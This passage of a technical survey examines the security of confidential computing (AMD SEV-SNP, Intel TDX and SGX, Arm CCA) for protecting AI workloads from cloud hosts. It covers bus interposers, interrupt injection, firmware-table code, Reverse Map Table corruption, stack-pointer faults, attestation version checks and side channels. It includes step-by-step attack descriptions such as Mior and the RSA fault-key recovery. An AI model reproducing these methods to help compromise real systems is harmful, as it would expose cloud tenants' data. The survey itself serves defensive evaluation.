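Intel faced the same question in October 2025, after two groups attacked SGX by placing a device on the memory bus. The WireTap researchers recorded ciphertext and built a dictionary from it. The Battering RAM researchers redirected memory accesses and could read and write protected memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use either method against SGX's attestation keys. It declined to issue a CVE, saying it had stated the limits of this memory encryption in 2021.

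These attacks targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (2025), by some of the WireTap researchers, extended the method to DDR5 servers, including those with Intel's Xeon 6 processors. Intel did not change its position in response.

Intel did suggest that customers choose machines that use authentication codes, which give some added protection against redirected memory accesses like those in Battering RAM. That mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel also made a suggestion similar to that of Rezabek and colleagues, that a platform's owner identify the certificates of its own processors so that customers know who controls the machine. Identifying the owner does not protect customers from the cloud provider itself.

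### Who should be responsible?

AMD and Intel expect programmers to write code that doesn't leak secrets and expect somebody else to guard the machine. There is a reasonable case for relying on programmers, because they know which of a program's values are secret and the processor can't identify them. In a small cryptographic routine, the fix may be as simple as a dummy addition.

The same advice is much harder to apply to a whole virtual machine. A guest that runs a language model contains an operating system, a tokenizer and a lot of other software that wasn't written to be constant-time. Tools can repair some of it automatically. Bertani and colleagues describe one, Cipherfix, which rewrites programs so that changes in their ciphertext don't reveal secrets, but they report that it can slow a program down by up to 40 times. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical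 Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that mitigations may be missing from default guest images and take expert knowledge to enable. It adds that for some leaks, software can't fully remove the risk and the hardware has to change.

Critics also object to how vendors present the products. *SEV-SNP Overview*, an AMD presentation by Singh, recommends the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", though it also says the protection works "in specific ways". Another AMD presentation has a threat model titled "Untrusted Cloud Provider", in which the provider is trusted only to keep the guest available. On Intel's website, Kodalapura lists protection against simple physical attacks such as "memory probing" among TDX's objectives.

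A cloud provider normally has physical access to its own machines. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), discussing the interposer attacks, calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The equipment reportedly costs less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). These prices weaken AMD's claim that bus attacks take significant resources, although the attacker still has to get to the server.

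Years before these attacks, AMD published what its product doesn't protect against, so it didn't break a written promise. But AMD describes a stronger product in its slogans than in its threat table.

### The French agency's judgment

In October 2025, ANSSI concluded that confidential computing is "not secure enough" to protect data from targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It acknowledged that no other hardware-based protection against administrators was commercially available.

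ANSSI's first reason is that customers can't check everything they are trusting. Attestation measures the software that starts first, and each stage must then verify the next. ANSSI found this chain impossible to verify in full on the cloud services that offered CVMs at the time. Providers often supplied the guest's first firmware without letting customers review it, and checks usually stopped once the operating system had started, before they reached the customer's own application. A dishonest administrator could exploit either gap to insert altered code.

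The guest also has to withstand a hostile host. Ordinary operating systems are built to trust the hardware, so a guest needs hardening against malicious interrupts, device data and other inputs. Side channels are even harder to defend against, and ANSSI notes several that the vendors don't claim to have mitigated.

ANSSI's other reasons are that researchers have regularly broken these protections over the past ten years and that no existing profile under Common Criteria, the international standard for security certification, covers running protected code on a remote machine. ANSSI also criticizes commercial providers for presenting the technology as equivalent to a customer's own servers even though chip vendors exclude physical attacks. The claim about physical attacks is slightly too broad, since vendors do cover some, such as reading a removed memory module, but it is accurate for Intel's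 and AMD's position on interposers.

ANSSI is also skeptical of "confidential services", where a provider runs its own software in a TEE on behalf of many users. It thinks users cannot meaningfully attest these services, and advises treating them with the same caution as ordinary services. A provider could answer at least part of this objection by publishing its code, making its builds reproducible and letting users check the measurement.

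The agency still recommends turning on CVMs where they are available. CVMs make it harder for other tenants to exploit side channels and for an administrator to read a customer's memory directly. Customers who think their provider might attack them should instead move to one they trust, or use dedicated hardware in a building they control.

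## How can an attacker get inside the protected virtual machine?

Memory encryption and attestation don't fix bugs in the guest's software. The host can try to take over the guest through the inputs it supplies, and anyone else can try to break in as they would into an ordinary server.

### Inputs from the host

A guest can't run without the host, which provides its virtual disk and network card, delivers its interrupts and describes the hardware to it at startup. Reshetova and Bilbao explain what this means for the kernel, the core of the operating system, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's official documentation.

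Linux developers traditionally worried about malicious programs on the machine, attackers on the network and, to a limited extent, people plugging in hostile devices. They trusted the hardware and firmware. Confidential computing adds a host that may misbehave, whether or not anyone intends it to. This host could:

- change the guest's firmware, kernel or startup settings, which the customer should catch through attestation
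- read, alter or replay data on its way to or from a device
- send malformed input, which could give the host control of the kernel if the code handles it badly
- send well-formed input with a harmful value or at a harmful moment

Harmful but well-formed input is especially hard to filter because it looks normal. For example, a host that sets the guest's clock back could make an expired security certificate look valid. A host that supplies predictable "random" numbers might be able to guess the keys the guest makes from them.

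### The kernel developers' dispute

In the January 2023 mailing-list thread *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, Reshetova asked how Linux developers wanted to review this threat model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, called it "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was, given all the other ways a hypervisor can interfere with a guest. He also said that SEV and TDX "really do not work".

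Kroah-Hartman also made the practical objection that nobody had designed Linux's drivers for PCI, the standard connection for internal devices, to withstand attacks from a device. He suggested that devices prove their identity, as processors do through attestation, and that guests refuse any device that can't. Linux already let administrators block a device until they decided to trust it.

David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat replied that a hostile device could claim any identity, and that the standards for authenticating PCI devices weren't ready. Authentication also wouldn't necessarily help with a virtual network card, because the untrusted hypervisor implements the card. Gilbert wanted to secure only the drivers that a confidential guest needs, and to have the guest encrypt whatever it stores or sends. Other developers pointed out that a host might still learn something from the timing of disk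 accesses. For this reason, some favored giving guests direct access to real devices, but Jason Wang (2023) noted in the same thread that an apparently real device might be software running on a network card.

James Bottomley thought that confidential computing could be useful without defeating every attack. In his view, customers could trust a cloud provider as long as the guest could always detect interference. This is a much weaker goal than preventing interference, since detecting a leak doesn't undo the theft of a prompt.

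Reshetova's side got its threat model into the kernel documentation. Kroah-Hartman was right that the drivers weren't ready, but authenticated devices would not have stopped the two attacks published the following year, because neither used a device. One of them also failed Bottomley's test, because the guest did not notice the interference.

### Heckler

x86 processors number their interrupts from 0 to 255, and the kernel responds to each by running a routine called a handler. Some interrupts come from devices, and others report errors such as division by zero. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Heckler*, had a hypervisor inject every number into guests to see which handlers would change a running program. Twelve did so on AMD SEV-SNP. Intel TDX blocked nearly all the low-numbered interrupts, but number 128 worked on both.

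Older 32-bit programs use interrupt 128 to request a service from the kernel. The kernel reads the service's number from a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, and writes the result to the same register. If the host injects the interrupt when no program has requested a service, the kernel overwrites whatever the running program had stored there.

The researchers used this against OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to a remote machine. When a user enters a wrong password, OpenSSH's password check leaves a 0 in the register. The hypervisor can tell from page faults when the check has finished and injects the interrupt at that moment. The kernel replaces the 0 with an error code, and OpenSSH treats any number other than 0 as a successful login. The same attack also worked on sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, so the researchers could take full control of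 the guest without decrypting its memory.

On SEV-SNP, the host could also fake errors such as an arithmetic overflow. Some programs discard the latest data point when an overflow occurs, so a host that fakes overflows at the right moments can choose which data such a program leaves out of an average. Schlüter and colleagues used this technique to change the results of statistical and text analysis, which could matter to a customer who uses a CVM for private data analytics.

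### WeSee

Some instructions need the hypervisor's help, but on SEV-SNP the hypervisor can't see the guest's registers. AMD therefore added exception 29, which runs a handler in the guest. The handler copies the necessary registers into memory shared with the host, waits for the host to respond and copies the answer back.

The same research group attacked this exception in *WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024). The hypervisor injects the exception when the guest doesn't need help and supplies a false reason for it. The guest's handler then gives the host the contents of a register that the guest never meant to share, or replaces them with a value from the host. By combining many such injections, the attack read and wrote the kernel's memory eight bytes at a time, at about nine operations per second.

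That was fast enough for three attacks. The researchers stole the keys of an encrypted web connection in about six seconds and decrypted the traffic they had recorded. They disabled the guest's firewall in under three seconds. They also planted code that gave them an administrator's command line in about 11 seconds. The web server in the first attack used an optional feature that passes its encryption keys to the kernel. An AI service using the same feature could expose its users' prompts and replies.

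### How vendors and developers responded

Intel and AMD acknowledged Heckler but classed it as a vulnerability in guest software, according to the researchers' website, *Heckler* (2024). Linux developers changed TDX guests to check whether interrupt 128 comes from outside, and disabled support for 32-bit programs by default on SEV-SNP. Faked errors on SEV-SNP still had no fix in April 2024. The kernel would have to redo the program's arithmetic to recognize a faked overflow.

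AMD's Linux patch for WeSee checks whether the interrupted instruction needed the hypervisor. But the handler copied the register before this check, so the host could still obtain eight bytes. Red Hat's bug record, opened by Keshri (2024), lists updates from May and June 2024. Intel's *Ahoi Attacks* (2024) confirms that WeSee does not affect TDX, which does not let the host inject the equivalent exception.

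AMD's processors also offer a more thorough defense, which lets the guest decide which interrupts to accept. Microsoft told the researchers that Azure was not vulnerable because it already used this protection. Ordinary Linux has been much slower to adopt it. In one version, called Alternate Injection, a small module in the guest's most privileged level receives interrupts from the host and controls their delivery. Melody Wang submitted patches for Linux guests only in July 2026 (*Alternate Injection*). Another version, Secure AVIC, filters interrupts in hardware. Linux 6.18 added guest support for it, according to the kernel's history log, but developers were still reviewing the hypervisor support in July 2026 (Lendacky, *x86/kvm*). Customers therefore have to ask which protection their provider has turned on.

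### Programs in the firmware tables

When a computer starts, its firmware gives the operating system a set of tables that describe the hardware, in a format called ACPI. These tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs. In a cloud, the host supplies the tables.

Takekoshi and colleagues (2025) showed in *BadAML* that a malicious host can use these programs to run arbitrary code inside a guest, bypassing attestation. Privasys (2026) explains in a proposed Linux patch that the programs can read and write any address in the guest, including its private memory. The processor allows this because the access comes from the guest's own kernel. Contrast was one affected product, and Corgea reproduces its advisory in *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*.

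The proposed fix restricts the table programs to unencrypted memory, which is all that legitimate ones needed in the researchers' tests. Takekoshi and colleagues found that this made each memory access by such a program 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows. The effect on the whole machine was negligible because these accesses are few and mostly happen during startup.

### Ordinary break-ins

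An attacker who doesn't control the host can still break into a guest over the network or through its software suppliers. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder who installs a rootkit (software that hides inside the kernel) and then steals a model's weights or tampers with its answers. The attestation report can stay valid throughout, for reasons that depend on how the intruder got in.

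If the model server, the program that receives prompts and runs the model, has a flaw that lets a malformed request run code, an attacker can use it to get inside the guest. The intruder changes the guest's memory after the launch measurement, so a new report will still contain the same hash and a genuine signature. Intel's extra registers for software that loads later don't solve this, because the guest's own software controls what is recorded in them and an intruder has no reason to record the exploit.

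An intruder who controls the kernel might also be able to request reports that contain the hash of their own public key. Even users who carefully checked the report would then encrypt their prompts with that key, and the intruder could read them.

A poisoned dependency is an outside software library that an attacker has altered. If the library is part of the measured software, the report accurately identifies malicious software. A reproducible build doesn't reveal the problem, because everyone who compiles the poisoned code gets the same hash. Someone has to read or test the code to find the malicious part. If the guest downloads the library after starting, the launch measurement doesn't cover it.

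An attacker with stolen administrator credentials may not need to change any software. They can log in as the administrator would, which leaves the measurement unchanged. A hostile host may not need stolen credentials, because cloud machines often receive the administrator's login key from the host when they first start. Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat warned in the 2023 thread that the host could substitute its own key, and he recommended that guests get such settings from a trusted source, such as an attestation server.

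### Locking out the operator

The operator of an AI service can prevent such logins by building a guest with no remote access or command line. This also helps assure users that the operator's staff can't read their prompts, but it keeps the staff from looking for intruders.

In an ordinary cloud, security tools can inspect a guest from the hypervisor, which is called virtual machine introspection. A rootkit can make the guest's own tools report false information, but the hypervisor reads the memory directly. Confidential computing blocks all hypervisor reads of the guest, including this inspection. The operator could run a monitoring program inside the guest instead, but a rootkit could deceive it, and the logs it sends out might contain prompts.

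### Inspecting an Arm guest from outside

RealmEye is an attempt to restore outside inspection for guests on Arm CCA. It adds the inspection code to the Realm Management Monitor, which manages those guests. An earlier system for AMD, 00SEVen, runs its inspector at the most privileged level inside the guest, but Arm has no equivalent level.

The host must call the Monitor each time it runs a guest. RealmEye scans the guest just before it resumes, so nothing in the guest can change during the scan. RealmEye reads the kernel's process list directly from memory. It also checks the table of addresses where the kernel's services begin, because rootkits often change these addresses to point to their own code. The Monitor encrypts the result, and the host forwards it to the guest's owner.

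A hostile host that knew a scan was coming could warn a rootkit to briefly restore the original addresses. To prevent this, RealmEye has a mode in which the Monitor chooses when to scan. Qu and colleagues say that the host can't tell which calls include a scan. But the host could presumably notice afterwards that a call took longer, so the intervals between scans would have to be unpredictable.

In a test against Diamorphine, an open-source rootkit, RealmEye found a process that the rootkit had hidden from the guest's own tools and flagged both addresses the rootkit had redirected. It raised no false alarms on a clean guest. However, Diamorphine is a fairly easy target because it leaves hidden processes in the kernel's process list. RealmEye's two checks would miss an attacker who logged in with stolen credentials and copied the weights using an ordinary program.

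All the measurements come from a simulator because no commercial hardware with CCA was available. Listing 50 processes took about 1.2 million processor cycles. Checking the table of services took 192 million, because RealmEye first has to search for the table, whose location changes each time the guest starts. Each command sent through the host took about half a millisecond. The simulator doesn't model caches, so these figures show which operations need the most processing but not how long a real server would pause.

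RealmEye would require customers to trust more code inside the Monitor, even though Qu and colleagues argue that it requires no new trust because customers already have to trust the Monitor. A bug in that code could expose every protected guest on the machine. A hostile host could apparently also save an encrypted "all clear" from the prototype and send it again after a break-in, because the 16-byte result contains only a process count and a status code, with no counter or timestamp, and the key is fixed. Qu and colleagues say that a production version should create a new key for each session through attestation, which would stop replays from earlier sessions.

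Users would also have to trust whoever receives the results. RealmEye's interface lets the guest's owner read any part of its memory, including any prompts there. If the owner is the company running the AI service, RealmEye restores the access the company gave up when it closed the guest. A version that returned only the process count and status code would be safer for users, if they could verify that the Monitor was running it.

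## How have hosts broken the isolation in software?

Researchers have also used control of the host to break the hardware's protections, which the attacks on guest software described so far left working. They did this without tampering with the hardware. Most published attacks of this kind target AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD accepts that they fall within its threat model, so it assigns CVEs and releases fixes. Customers can often, but not always, tell from an attestation report whether a machine has a particular fix.

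### How the Reverse Map Table gets its first entries

AMD's Reverse Map Table records who owns each page of memory. The table relies on its own entries for protection, so it is exposed until those entries are written. Schlüter and Shinde call this a "Catch-22" in their RMPocalypse paper.

When SEV-SNP starts, the security co-processor writes the table's first entries while a barrier in the memory controller keeps the main processor cores from changing that part of memory. Once the table is ready, the barrier is removed, and the hypervisor can then change an entry only through special instructions that check each request.

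The co-processor also keeps a Guest Context Page for each guest, which holds the information for the guest's attestation reports and a setting that shows whether the guest's owner allows debugging. If the owner does, the hypervisor can have the co-processor decrypt the guest's memory or encrypt new data into it. Several attacks end with the host turning on debugging without permission, which lets it read and change the guest's memory without breaking the encryption.

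These arrangements work only if the co-processor's reads and writes reach the right memory and its changes stay there. Its requests cross an interconnect that AMD calls the Infinity Fabric, and the host can configure parts of this interconnect. Researchers at ETH Zurich have published five attacks that interfere with the co-processor's access to memory.

### Old values in the cache

When a processor core writes to memory, it usually changes a copy in its cache first, and the new value reaches memory later. RMPocalypse exploits this delay. Before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor writes its own values to addresses that the table will occupy and leaves them in the cache. The barrier can't prevent this because it only blocks requests that reach the memory controller. The co-processor then sets up the table correctly, and the barrier is removed. Schlüter and Shinde explain that the hypervisor can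 then flush its old values from the cache to memory, where they overwrite the table.

The attack needs only a single write to the table and has a 100% success rate, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker must control the hypervisor. AMD published the flaw as CVE-2025-0033 in October 2025. In *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, the server maker Thomas-Krenn lists servers from three processor generations as affected: Zen 3 (EPYC 7003), Zen 4 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9005). The fixed firmware for Zen 5 is TurinPI 1.0.0.6, according to GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-0033* (2025). AMD had released that package to server makers in June 2025.

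*Staleus* also exploits differences between the cache and memory, but without needing to interfere with the table's setup. Normally, when the co-processor accesses memory, the hardware first checks whether a core has a newer copy in its cache. Some devices can skip this check to save time. Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could change a setting to make the co-processor skip it too. AMD's public processor code didn't describe the setting, but the researchers found its name in Linux driver files for AMD graphics chips from 2017, which use the same interconnect.

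Without the check, the co-processor may read an old value from memory while a core's cache holds a newer one. A core may also flush its old copy later and overwrite newer data from the co-processor. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* warns that the co-processor could lose a guest's most recent changes when it copies a page.

Schlüter and Shinde used the flaw to forge a Guest Context Page and turn on debugging in a fully attested guest. They could then read and write its memory, insert their own code, and bias the random number generator in its Linux kernel, which could weaken any keys the guest generates later. The attack succeeded every time on two server processors, the Zen 4 EPYC 9124 and the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They reported the flaw to AMD in September 2025, and AMD assigned it CVE-2025-54509.

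### Writes that never reach memory

The interconnect's routing rules send requests for some addresses to memory and others to attached devices. The boot firmware is supposed to lock these rules by making two calls to the co-processor. In the Fabricked attack, malicious firmware skips those calls, according to Tom's Hardware.

The attacker then adds a rule that assigns the table's addresses to a device. The interconnect should ignore this rule when the co-processor writes to memory, but it applies device rules first. The co-processor's writes disappear, and SEV-SNP reports a successful start although the table was never set up properly. The attacker can then read the guest's memory and forge its attestation reports.

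AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) assigns this flaw CVE-2025-54510. Its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. AMD released the main server fixes to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. Until then, customers could have insisted on the newest firmware, but they had no public bulletin explaining why it mattered.

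### Mior, step by step

Mior also redirects the co-processor's writes, but to a device that can respond when the co-processor reads them back. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs to control the hypervisor, the boot firmware and a device on the PCIe link, such as a graphics card. A cloud provider controls all three on its own machines, and AI servers usually contain graphics cards.

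The attack works as follows:

1. The researchers modify the boot firmware so that it leaves the interconnect's routing settings unlocked.
2. They redirect the co-processor's writes from the table's place in main memory to memory on the graphics card.
3. The co-processor sets up the table. The researchers believe that it reads the values back to check them, which the card allows, so SEV-SNP starts without an error.
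4. Part of the real table remains uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table's protections.
5. The hypervisor turns on debugging for a guest whose owner had disabled it, and uses the co-processor's debug commands to read and write the guest's memory.

This worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. It worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the co-processor decrypts the memory for the attacker.

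In another test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless guest into a malicious one. The co-processor then signed attestation reports that contained the harmless guest's hash. A customer who checked the hash and signature would find nothing wrong, and might send the attacker's guest prompts or the key to a model's weights.

The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no machine of either generation whose boot firmware they could change. Because Mior requires changing the firmware, it is harder for an outsider who has only broken into a running hypervisor, but it is still within AMD's threat model.

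In November 2026, AMD listed a fix in SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a platform firmware update in December. The researchers say Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked flaw and its fix, but their page, *Mior* (2026), describes the attack as corrupting the interconnect's routing "yet again". AMD's fixes for individual routing flaws therefore haven't ruled out further attacks of this type.

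### What BreakFAST adds

The interconnect also has a control network, which contains the settings for components throughout the chip. The main cores have the lowest level of access to it, and the co-processor has the highest. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that BreakFAST redirects the co-processor's writes to on-chip components. This lets the hypervisor use the co-processor's privileges to change settings it couldn't change itself.

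The BreakFAST attack turned off a protection that stops attached devices from reading a guest's memory. Researchers also forged attestation reports and turned on debugging. Unlike Fabricked and Mior, the attack needs only control of the hypervisor.

In its May 2026 bulletin, AMD credits BreakFAST's three researchers with reporting CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, though it doesn't use the attack's name. AMD (2026) warns that the second flaw could let an attacker run code on the co-processor, and rates its severity at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. AMD released fixes for both flaws on Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers in November and December 2025. For Zen 3 servers, it lists only the first flaw, with a fix from December 2025.

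### Changing what a running guest does

A hypervisor can also interfere with the guest's calculations without changing the table. A program keeps temporary values on a stack in memory, along with the address to return to when each routine ends. A register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. If the pointer moves at the wrong time, the program may read the wrong value or continue from the wrong place.

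Many AMD cores can run two hardware threads at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT), so a hypervisor can run a guest on one thread and its own code on the other. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found an undocumented setting that turns off the core's stack engine, the circuit that tracks recent changes to the stack pointer. The setting applies to the whole core, but the processor doesn't synchronize it properly between the two threads.

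Suppose the guest puts two 8-byte values on its stack just as the hypervisor turns the engine off. The values reach memory, but the stack pointer doesn't move. When the hypervisor turns the engine back on, the delayed 16-byte change takes effect all at once. The researchers could shift the guest's stack pointer in either direction, by up to 640 bytes at a time, by preparing such changes and releasing them at chosen moments.

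They used this to log in to a guest through OpenSSH without the password, gain administrator rights through sudo, and run their own code in the guest's kernel. They also stole a 2,048-bit RSA key, which a server can use to sign messages and prove its identity.

The RSA attack needed only one faulty signature. An RSA key depends on two secret primes, p and q, and their public product N. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for p and for q, then combine the results. The researchers corrupted the half for q. If m is the number being signed, s the faulty signature and e the public exponent, then sᵉ − m is still a multiple of p but no longer of q. The greatest common divisor of sᵉ − m and N is therefore p, which anyone can calculate quickly. Dividing N by p gives q, and the private key can be calculated from the two primes.

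Zhang and colleagues found the synchronization bug on all eight processors they list, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. StackWarp worked on the only two that support SEV, a Zen 2 server processor and a Zen 4 one. AMD lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers as affected. It rates CVE-2025-29943 as low or medium severity, depending on the version of the scoring system. That seems too low for an attack that can take over the guest's kernel. AMD released microcode fixes in July 2025, six months before the researchers published. On an unpatched machine, the provider can turn off SMT, though this reduces processing capacity.

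CacheWarp, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, caused a guest to lose changes it had made to memory. The hypervisor first saved the changes the attacker wanted to keep, then used a processor instruction that empties the cache without saving its contents. If a program had just replaced "access allowed" with "access denied", the guest might read the old value and let the attacker in. Zhang and colleagues report that microcode updates mitigate CacheWarp on Zen 3 and that AMD fixed it on Zen 4.

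A host that could replace the microcode would have even more control. EntrySign exploited weak cryptography in AMD's update process to load unauthorized microcode. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2024-56161 and began releasing fixes in December 2024.

### Reading what a guest leaves in the cache

Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data without changing the guest's memory. When an AMD core looks for data in its fastest cache, it guesses the location from a short tag calculated from the address, before it has finished checking the full address. Different addresses can have the same tag, so the core sometimes briefly uses the wrong data. That data can affect the timing of other instructions, and an attacker can work out the data from the timing.

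AMD had disclosed a group of these flaws, Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. The attacks known then used tags calculated from virtual addresses, the addresses that ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also calculates tags from physical addresses during some of its internal work, and that AMD's earlier fixes left gaps.

A hypervisor can exploit this by making a guest fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache, and it doesn't do its usual cleanup. In tests on EPYC server processors, the researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key this way. Skyfall can also read guest memory, but only to a limited extent.

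To recover the disk key, the researchers changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't make that change. The researchers say that a hypervisor could instead single-step the guest until the key reached the registers. Their test shows that Skyfall can leak a key, but it didn't include stopping an unmodified guest at the right moment.

AMD normally tells programmers to deal with cache side channels themselves, but it treated Skyfall as a flaw in its processors and assigned it CVE-2026-40671. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026. In mid-November, The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware that month.

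### Flaws in Intel's TDX software

Intel's TDX doesn't depend on a co-processor like AMD's, but a bug in the TDX module, which manages the guest's memory mappings, could be similarly serious.

In November 2026, Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). They were among more than 200 vulnerabilities, some still without a fix, that Intel and AMD announced in that month's security updates. TDX customers therefore need to keep up with updates as much as AMD customers do.

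The longer list of named attacks on AMD isn't good evidence that TDX is safer. Five of those attacks come from researchers at one university who kept finding related problems in the same part of AMD's design. A similar effort aimed at TDX might find more problems in it as well.

### How customers can check for a fix

AMD delivers fixes through updates to the co-processor's firmware, the processor's microcode, or both. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a provider can load some updates while the machine is running. Others come with a new BIOS and take effect after a restart. Server makers have to adapt and distribute BIOS updates, so a particular machine may get the fix well after AMD releases it.

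The attestation report contains security version numbers for several parts of the trusted firmware and for the microcode. AMD raises the relevant number when it fixes a serious flaw. The customer compares each number with the minimum in AMD's bulletin and should refuse to send secrets if any number is too low.

To keep old firmware from posing as new, AMD makes the signing key depend on these version numbers through a chain of hashes. A hash function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Each chip has a secret root seed, and version numbers run from 0 to 255. For version v, the chip hashes the seed 255 − v times:

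seed for version v = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root seed)

Version 28 therefore uses 227 hashes and version 27 uses 228. Firmware with version 28's value can hash it once more to get version 27's, but firmware with version 27's value can't reverse the hash to get version 28's. The chip does this for each layer of firmware and for the microcode, then derives the signing key from the result. The customer checks the signature with a certificate that AMD issues for each combination of chip and versions.

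The table shows the minimum version numbers in AMD's bulletins for three attacks, as published by May 2026. The numbers are hexadecimal, as in the bulletins.

| Attack | Zen 3 (EPYC 7003) | Zen 4 (EPYC 9004) | Zen 5 (EPYC 9005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | SNP firmware 1D, mitigation bit 4 | SNP firmware 1C | SNP firmware 5 |
| BreakFAST | SNP firmware 1D, mitigation bit 4 (one of the two flaws) | Bootloader C | TEE firmware 2 |
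| StackWarp | Microcode DE or 47, depending on the model | Microcode 56, 51 or 1B, depending on the model | Microcode 51 or 4E, depending on the model |

On a Zen 4 server, a customer who wants protection from all three attacks has to check three separate numbers. The guest's measurement does not show whether any of these fixes is in place.

Checking the firmware versions should also help against Mior's copied measurements. The researchers copied the measurement in their test but not the firmware version, which the signing key still depends on. Once AMD has released the complete fix, a customer can refuse reports from machines without it.

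### When the report can't show whether a machine is safe

Some fixes have no version number that customers can check. AMD gives none for StackWarp on its EPYC 8004 servers, so a customer has to trust the provider's claim that the machine has the update. For a few other fixes, AMD uses a yes-or-no bit instead of a version number. One such bit, in the attestation report's platform information, is for a co-processor fix that AMD released for Zen 3 servers in December 2025. Software that compares only version numbers would miss this bit.

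Another gap is that a report directly covers only some optional protections. According to AMD's primer, it shows whether ciphertext hiding and Trusted I/O, a feature for protected devices, are on. It doesn't directly show whether the others are on, even if the processor supports them and has the latest firmware.

On Zen 3 (Milan) servers, the firmware version in an attestation report may be false. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from an EPYC 7413, which lets an attacker sign a report for any firmware version. Earlier researchers had extracted the seed by physically disturbing the chip's voltage.

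Shen and Qin started by installing old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Updates don't prevent this because the flaw is in code that AMD built permanently into the chip. The hash chain should have limited the damage, since old firmware can't calculate a newer version's key. However, their code could alter the fuses that store the root seed, even though it couldn't read them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If an attempt to set a fuse to 1 changed the chip's signing key, the fuse must have been 0. Otherwise, it was already 1. Doing this for all 256 fuses reveals the original seed. The researchers found another method, which tricks the chip into running their own firmware under a higher version number.

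AMD published a security brief about the first part of the attack in May 2026. It had replied in April that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" about the fuses, because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw. This is a poor reason, because AMD designed the versioned keys to stop an attacker who breaks old firmware from impersonating a newer version, and Shen and Qin showed that such an attacker can still do so on Milan.

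Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Their proposed fixes change the chip's permanent code, its key derivation or its fuse controller, so they are mainly useful for future processors. A customer who doesn't trust the provider should therefore not rely on a Milan server's attestation report, even if it shows the latest firmware version.

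## What can a host observe while the isolation holds?

Even on a fully patched machine, a host can learn a lot about a guest through side channels, which chip makers mostly exclude from their threat models.

How much the host learns depends on how finely it can measure. Suppose a program in the guest reads entry A of a table if a secret bit is 0 and entry B if it is 1. The host can't read the table or the bit, but it can work out the bit if it can tell which entry the program read.

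### Requests and memory use

Even when a guest encrypts its network messages and its disk, the host sees the size and timing of each message and which disk blocks the guest uses. If the table's entries A and B were in separate disk blocks, the host would see which one the guest fetched. If the table is already in memory, the host learns nothing about the bit from the disk requests.

*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) explains that the host can also estimate how much memory a guest is using, because new allocations tend to cause page faults, which ordinary performance tools count. This could matter in a system that combines many people's data, if one person's data makes the program use noticeably more memory. Memory use doesn't reveal the bit in the two-entry table example, because the table takes up the same amount of memory whatever the bit is.

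### Page faults

Researchers introduced the controlled channel in 2015 as an attack on Intel's SGX. A malicious operating system marked an enclave's pages as missing. When the enclave used one, the processor stopped it with a page fault and gave the operating system the page number. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* repeats an example from the original paper, in which a program calls different functions to greet men and women. If the functions are on different pages, the page fault reveals the user's sex. Even when several functions share a page, the order of the faults can show which of them ran.

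On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can still make a guest's pages unavailable in this way. The processor also reports whether the guest was fetching an instruction or accessing data. On TDX, the hypervisor can't edit the page tables itself, but it can have the TDX module block part of the guest's memory and unblock it later. Hypervisors use these commands to reclaim memory or move a running guest to another machine. A malicious hypervisor can block everything except the page in use, and so record the order in which the guest uses its pages.

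*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* argues that TDX is as exposed to page-fault attacks as SGX was in 2015, except that the host must first find where the guest's operating system has put the relevant pages. The host can locate them by running the same program with known inputs and comparing the faults.

Page faults reveal the secret bit if A and B are on different 4-kilobyte pages. If they share a page, the host needs a finer measurement.

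### Cache state

Caches store data in 64-byte lines, so a page contains 64 lines. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the host fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the guest run, then measures how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read suggests that the guest's data has pushed the host's out. If A and B are in different lines, the host may be able to tell which one the guest read.

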